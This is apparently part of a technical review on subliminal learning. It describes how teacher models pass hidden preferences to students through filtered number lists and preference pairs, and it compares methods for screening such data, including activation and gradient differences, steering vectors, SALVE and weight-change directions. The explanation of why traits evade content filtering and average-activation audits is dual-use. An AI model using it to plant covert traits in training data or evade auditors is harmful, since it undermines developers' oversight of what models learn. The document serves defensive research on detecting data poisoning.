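The lens identified a cat preference in a student trained on number lists, but it did so by comparing the trained student with the original model. A developer who wants to screen the lists before training has only the original model, so they have to compare its activations on the lists with its activations on other text. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) made this comparison in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, and the difference in average activations did not reveal the animal.

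### Number lists in the untrained model

Hadley and Gultepe worked with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and gave each teacher a favourite animal by either prompting or steering. For prompting, they used a system prompt to tell the teacher to love the animal. For steering, they added a vector for the animal to the teacher's activations at one layer while it wrote the lists. To make the vector for cats, they recorded the activation at the end of a prompt asking the model to talk about cats, then subtracted the average over 55 animals. Students trained on lists from either kind of teacher acquired the preference.

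The screening test used 512 lists from a steered teacher and 512 control lists from the same model without any bias. The untrained model processed both sets, and its average activation on one was subtracted from its average on the other. If the difference held the trait, it should have resembled the vector used to steer the teacher, but the two were not correlated for any animal. Applying the logit lens to the difference gave meaningless tokens, and steering with it produced no coherent preference.

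This is a strong negative result for average activations, since the right answer was a single known vector. It doesn't establish Hadley and Gultepe's claim that the activations contain no trace at all. Using all 30,000 of their lists per animal would have cut the sampling noise almost eightfold, and the test could not have detected a pattern that leaves the average unchanged.

They then repeated the comparison with gradients, which describe how the loss on each list would change if the activation changed. In Gemma, the average gradient on each animal's lists correlated clearly with that animal's vector, and steering with the gradient moderately raised the preference. In Llama, the correlation was weaker and steering had no useful effect. The logit lens didn't reveal the animal in either model, so an auditor without the right vectors to compare against would probably have missed the signal.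 For lists from prompted teachers, neither the logit lens nor steering revealed anything relevant in the activations or gradients.

### Why a gradient can hold what an activation lacks

An activation depends on the text so far, but a gradient also depends on how the model's prediction compares with the next token, and a teacher's bias affects which token that is.

Suppose the next number in a list is either 7 or 4, and the untrained model gives each a probability of 0.50. Steering the teacher towards cats happens to raise the probability of 7 to 0.52. At the token just before this number, the untrained model's activation is the same whichever number follows. At the number itself, the average activation differs between the two datasets by

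$$0.02\,[\,\mathbf{a}(7) - \mathbf{a}(4)\,].$$

So there is a difference, but it points from one numeral to another and need not have anything to do with cats.

Now let the log-odds of 7 over 4 equal the activation's component along the cat vector. The gradient of the loss along that component is −0.5 when the list contains a 7 and +0.5 when it contains a 4. On the control lists these average to zero. On the teacher's lists they average to

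$$0.52 \times (-0.5) + 0.48 \times 0.5 = -0.02,$$

and since training moves against the gradient, it pushes the activation towards cats.

The same holds more generally. If the teacher adds a small vector **v** to an activation **h**, the average training push on **h** at the next token is approximately

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\mathcal{L}] \approx \mathbf{F}\mathbf{v},$$

where **F** is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the activation. The push never points away from **v**, because **v**ᵀ**F****v** can't be negative. But **F** can turn the vector a long way, so the match may be weak. A system prompt makes the match harder still, because it changes activations at many tokens and layers, and no single **v** describes all of that.

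Gradients also vary in how well they identify the lists that carry the trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) ranked number lists and single tokens by their estimated influence on a student's preference, in three models with three animals each. For dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, training on only the top-ranked 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on everything. For elephants in the same model, the ranking separated the data much less clearly. Ranking whole lists instead of tokens worked less well, and in OLMo-3-7B it failed for two of the three animals.

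The signal may be too sparse to detect in an average over a whole list. Earlier research found much of it in "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. These make up about 10% of the tokens in the lists that Weckbecker and colleagues used. Averaging over a list mixes them with the other 90%, which carry little of the signal. Any average over the dataset would probably have a weak signal for the same reason.

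### Teacher and student vectors

Blank and colleagues explain how the signal reaches the student. Their main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B with prompted teachers, and they define two vectors over a set of number prompts *x*:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{original}}(\text{trait prompt}, x) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,],$$

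$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,].$$

The teacher vector is the difference in one model's activations under two system prompts, and the student vector is the difference between two models' activations on the same text. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily for every trait. For a control student trained on lists from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

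Four interventions tested whether the vectors cause the transfer.

| Intervention | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|
| Add the student vector to the original model | Much more frequent |
| Replace the student's component along its vector with the original model's | Falls by more than half |
| Write the lists with the teacher vector added and no trait prompt, then train a student | Much more frequent than in the original model |
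| Remove the teacher vector from the prompted teacher while it writes the lists | The student hardly acquires it |

The last row is the most informative, because the student failed to learn the trait even though the system prompt was still there. The results also held for a teacher finetuned to like cats, and for training data made of code or paraphrased text. However, the layer and strength varied from test to test, and the student vector alone didn't reproduce the whole preference in Qwen. Blank and colleagues therefore claim only that a single vector is the main route.

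This process is called steering vector distillation. Adding a cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in meaningless ways. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the shifted numbers. A student model trained on the filtered text can predict those numbers better by learning the same vector, which then makes it talk about cats too.

Adding half the teacher vector in every layer at the marker that opens the assistant's turn lowered the original model's loss on the teacher's number lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token. That is about a third of the improvement from giving the model the teacher's system prompt.

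When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, the students' activations moved towards those vectors too, with cosine similarities above 0.5, but no trait appeared. A trait therefore transfers only if the student learns the vector and the vector changes behaviour.

### Which traits transfer, and to which models

This implies that if adding the teacher vector to the original model doesn't make it name an animal, training on the lists shouldn't either. Blank and colleagues checked 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found that how often the steered model named an animal correlated with how often the trained model did, at 0.752. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred through training. Peacocks were an exception, since steering worked well but the preference transferred only after ten epochs of training, not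 after two. The prediction is useful for understanding the process, but we can't use it to screen unfamiliar data, because computing the teacher vector requires the teacher's system prompt.

The shift in the numbers depends on the particular model, so other models mostly don't pick up the trait. Blank and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on cat lists from the 7-billion-parameter version.

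| Student | Names cats before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.5B | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| 3B | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| 7B | 2.0 | 67.7 |
| 14B | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Transfer between Qwen and OLMo also failed for cats, dogs and tigers. The largest rise was 1.3 percentage points.

Changing the model does not always prevent the transfer, however. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied preference pairs instead of number lists. They scored 740,000 existing pairs by how much a sycophantic system prompt increased a small OLMo model's preference for the accepted response, and kept 25,000 of the highest-scoring pairs. DPO on these pairs also made four unrelated models more sycophantic. Unlike arbitrary numbers, which have very little meaning, real responses have meaning that different models share.

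### LoRA and adaptive optimizers

Transfer also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues observed transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B when they used LoRA with the Adam optimizer. Full finetuning never raised the preference above the original model's, and neither did LoRA with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even when they adjusted the learning rate to reach a similar final loss.

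SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a parameter whose gradient is typically 10 moves 100 times as far as one whose gradient is typically 0.1. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the two move about equally far. In these LoRAs, a small fraction of the parameters had very large gradients, and the push towards the teacher vector was weak but consistent. Under SGD, the large gradients outweigh that push. To check this, Blank and colleagues froze the roughly 10% of parameters to which Adam gave the smallest steps and gave all the others one common step size. The preference transferred again, so it seems to transfer under Adam because Adam suppresses the large gradients.

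It is unclear how widely these results hold. Blank and colleagues mention that another team obtained subliminal learning with SGD after tuning the optimizer's settings, but they could not reproduce this themselves. They also found that full finetuning on lists from strongly steered teachers did pass on traits such as talking like a pirate, though less than LoRA did.

Data can carry a trait even if a student trained on them doesn't learn it. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, Llama students hardly changed when trained with standard LoRAs on lists from prompted teachers. The same lists did transfer the teachers' preference when the researchers trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the vectors that enter the first layer. The researchers suggest that training this matrix is more like learning a new system prompt than changing the later weights is.

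### Whether prompted teachers pass on a vector

Hadley and Gultepe agree with Blank and colleagues that students of steered teachers learn the teacher's vector. The average shift in such a student's activations peaked sharply at the layer where the teacher had been steered, and the logit lens decoded it as "Cats" or "owl". The two groups disagree about prompted teachers. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students of prompted teachers acquired the preference, but the shift in their activations resembled the animal vector only slightly, just before the output.

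| | Aligned vector | No clear match |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B | Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Reference vector | The shift caused by the system prompt on number prompts | The activation for one animal minus the average for 55 |
| Where the student's shift is measured | The marker that opens the assistant's turn | The numbers in the answer |
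| Gradient on prompted data | A small component along the reference vector, after subtracting the gradient on neutral lists | Nothing relevant, with no neutral gradient subtracted |

The two teams may disagree partly because they compared the student with different reference vectors, although this is conjecture. A system prompt to love cats, given to a model that is continuing a list of numbers, may shift its activations in a different direction from a request to talk about cats. The student could then closely match the shift from the system prompt but hardly resemble the animal vector, and both teams' measurements would be correct.

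Mean-centring alone is probably not the reason. The animal vector excludes whatever all 55 animals share, so it could miss a student that had mainly learned to have a favourite animal. But Blank and colleagues also subtracted the part their vectors shared across traits, and each student still matched only its own teacher.

Another result from Hadley and Gultepe doesn't depend on a reference vector. They froze the model and trained a single vector at one layer on the prompted lists. This produced no reliable preference, while the same procedure on steered lists worked better than a full LoRA. One conjecture is that a system prompt's effect in these models doesn't fit into one vector at one layer. Blank and colleagues went beyond one layer in some of their tests, adding the student vector at every layer in Qwen.

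Differences between training setups may matter as much as the choice of reference vector. Hadley and Gultepe's prompted Llama 3.1 8B students named the target animal almost every time, whereas Hu and colleagues saw hardly any change in the same model when it was trained on a third as many lists. Measuring one student's shift against both reference vectors would show, with little extra work, how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of vector.

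### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Most of these tests require the animal's name. Hu and colleagues avoid this by searching for the system prompt that best explains the data. If a teacher with prompt *s*\* wrote the answers, the expected loss of the original model under another prompt *s* is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^{*})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

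KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. The teacher's own prompt therefore gives the lowest loss, at least in expectation and before any filtering.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the SALVE method replaces the prompt's tokens with 128 vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the loss on the data. It then asks the same model to repeat its system prompt in words. The answer is often generic, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence and keeps the candidates with the lowest loss.

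On lists from prompted Qwen2.5-7B teachers, 18 of 20 SALVE runs returned a prompt that named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed prompts after seeing examples and scores, never did. SALVE also named the animal for Llama lists that had hardly changed the students trained on them. When the researchers diluted the Qwen lists with unbiased numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same proportion of biased lists that began to change students. This fits the gradient argument, because SALVE uses the loss on the data and not just the activations.

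The search was much less reliable for steered teachers. In about a third of those runs, it found a prompt with the animal's name but selected a more generic one that fitted the data better. The recovered text can also include invented details. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being judgemental about carbohydrates.

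Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, published an unsupervised method in October 2026 that looks at weights instead. It requires several datasets on different tasks from one teacher. They finetune a separate copy of the original model on each, and record the change in weights, Δ. The tasks differ, so the weight changes that serve them should vary a lot between datasets, while a trait of the teacher should appear in all of them to a similar degree. The estimated trait direction is

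$$\hat{\mathbf{u}} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta},$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and *S* is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets.

In an invented example, four weight changes have the trait on axis 1 and task skill on axis 2: (0.9, 2), (1.1, 2), (0.9, 10) and (1.1, 10). Their average is (1, 6), which points mostly along the skill axis. The variances on the two axes are 0.01 and 16, and dividing each component of the average by its variance gives (100, 0.375), which points almost exactly along the trait axis.

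Egan and colleagues tested this with animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B on ten tasks, including lists of names, code, maths reasoning and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the weight change for the tenth. At the right strength, this removed the preference without harming performance on the task. Subtracting the component at several times its full size made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. An auditor could learn from these mentions that the direction concerns that animal, but not whether the model likes or dislikes it, because subtracting more than the whole component reverses its sign.

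The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait. It would also pick up anything else that every finetune shares, such as the general drift that neutral finetuning controls are meant to measure. All the datasets in the experiments came from the same system prompt, which makes it more likely that the trait is equally present in each, as the method assumes.

Egan and colleagues write that all existing defences require knowing the trait, but SALVE, which had appeared a month earlier, does not. They also cite one study that probes a dataset through its average representation, *From Data to Behavior* by Wang, Xu and colleagues. *From Data to Behavior* makes its forecasts by adding a dataset's average activation to the untrained model.

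That study did find a sign of the trait in activations. The researchers applied the logit lens to 200 examples meant to teach a preference for New York City and 200 ordinary ones. The city's probability was about the same in both sets near the start of the text, but later it was higher in the preference data, for both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B. Filtered ordinary language might keep faint traces of a subject that numbers never had, which could explain why Hadley and Gultepe found no such sign. The sign also predicted behavior poorly, since Qwen3-14B named New York far less often after training on either kind of data.

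### What each method needs beforehand

All the methods need access to a model's internals or weights, but their other requirements differ. For number lists, the model should be the one that the teacher started from.

| Method | Trait | Teacher | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation difference | Candidate vectors, to check for a match | Not needed | Lists from an unbiased model |
| Average gradient | Candidate vectors | Not needed | Not used by Hadley and Gultepe |
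| Teacher and student vectors | Known | Its system prompt, or the finetuned teacher | A neutral prompt |
| Adding the dataset's average activation | Candidate traits to ask about | Not needed | Ordinary data, to interpret the result |
| Gradient-based data attribution | Known, plus a student that has it | Not needed | Optional |
| Divergence tokens | Not needed in principle | Teachers with other preferences, for comparison | Not needed |
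| SALVE | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, but useful for spotting false alarms |
| Shared direction in weight changes | Not needed | Several datasets known to come from the same one | Neutral finetunes, to rule out drift |

SALVE is the most practical choice here for a single dataset of unknown origin, because it can identify a trait that nobody thought to test for. If it returns only a generic prompt, the data could still have come from a steered teacher or from a different model than the one the auditor used.
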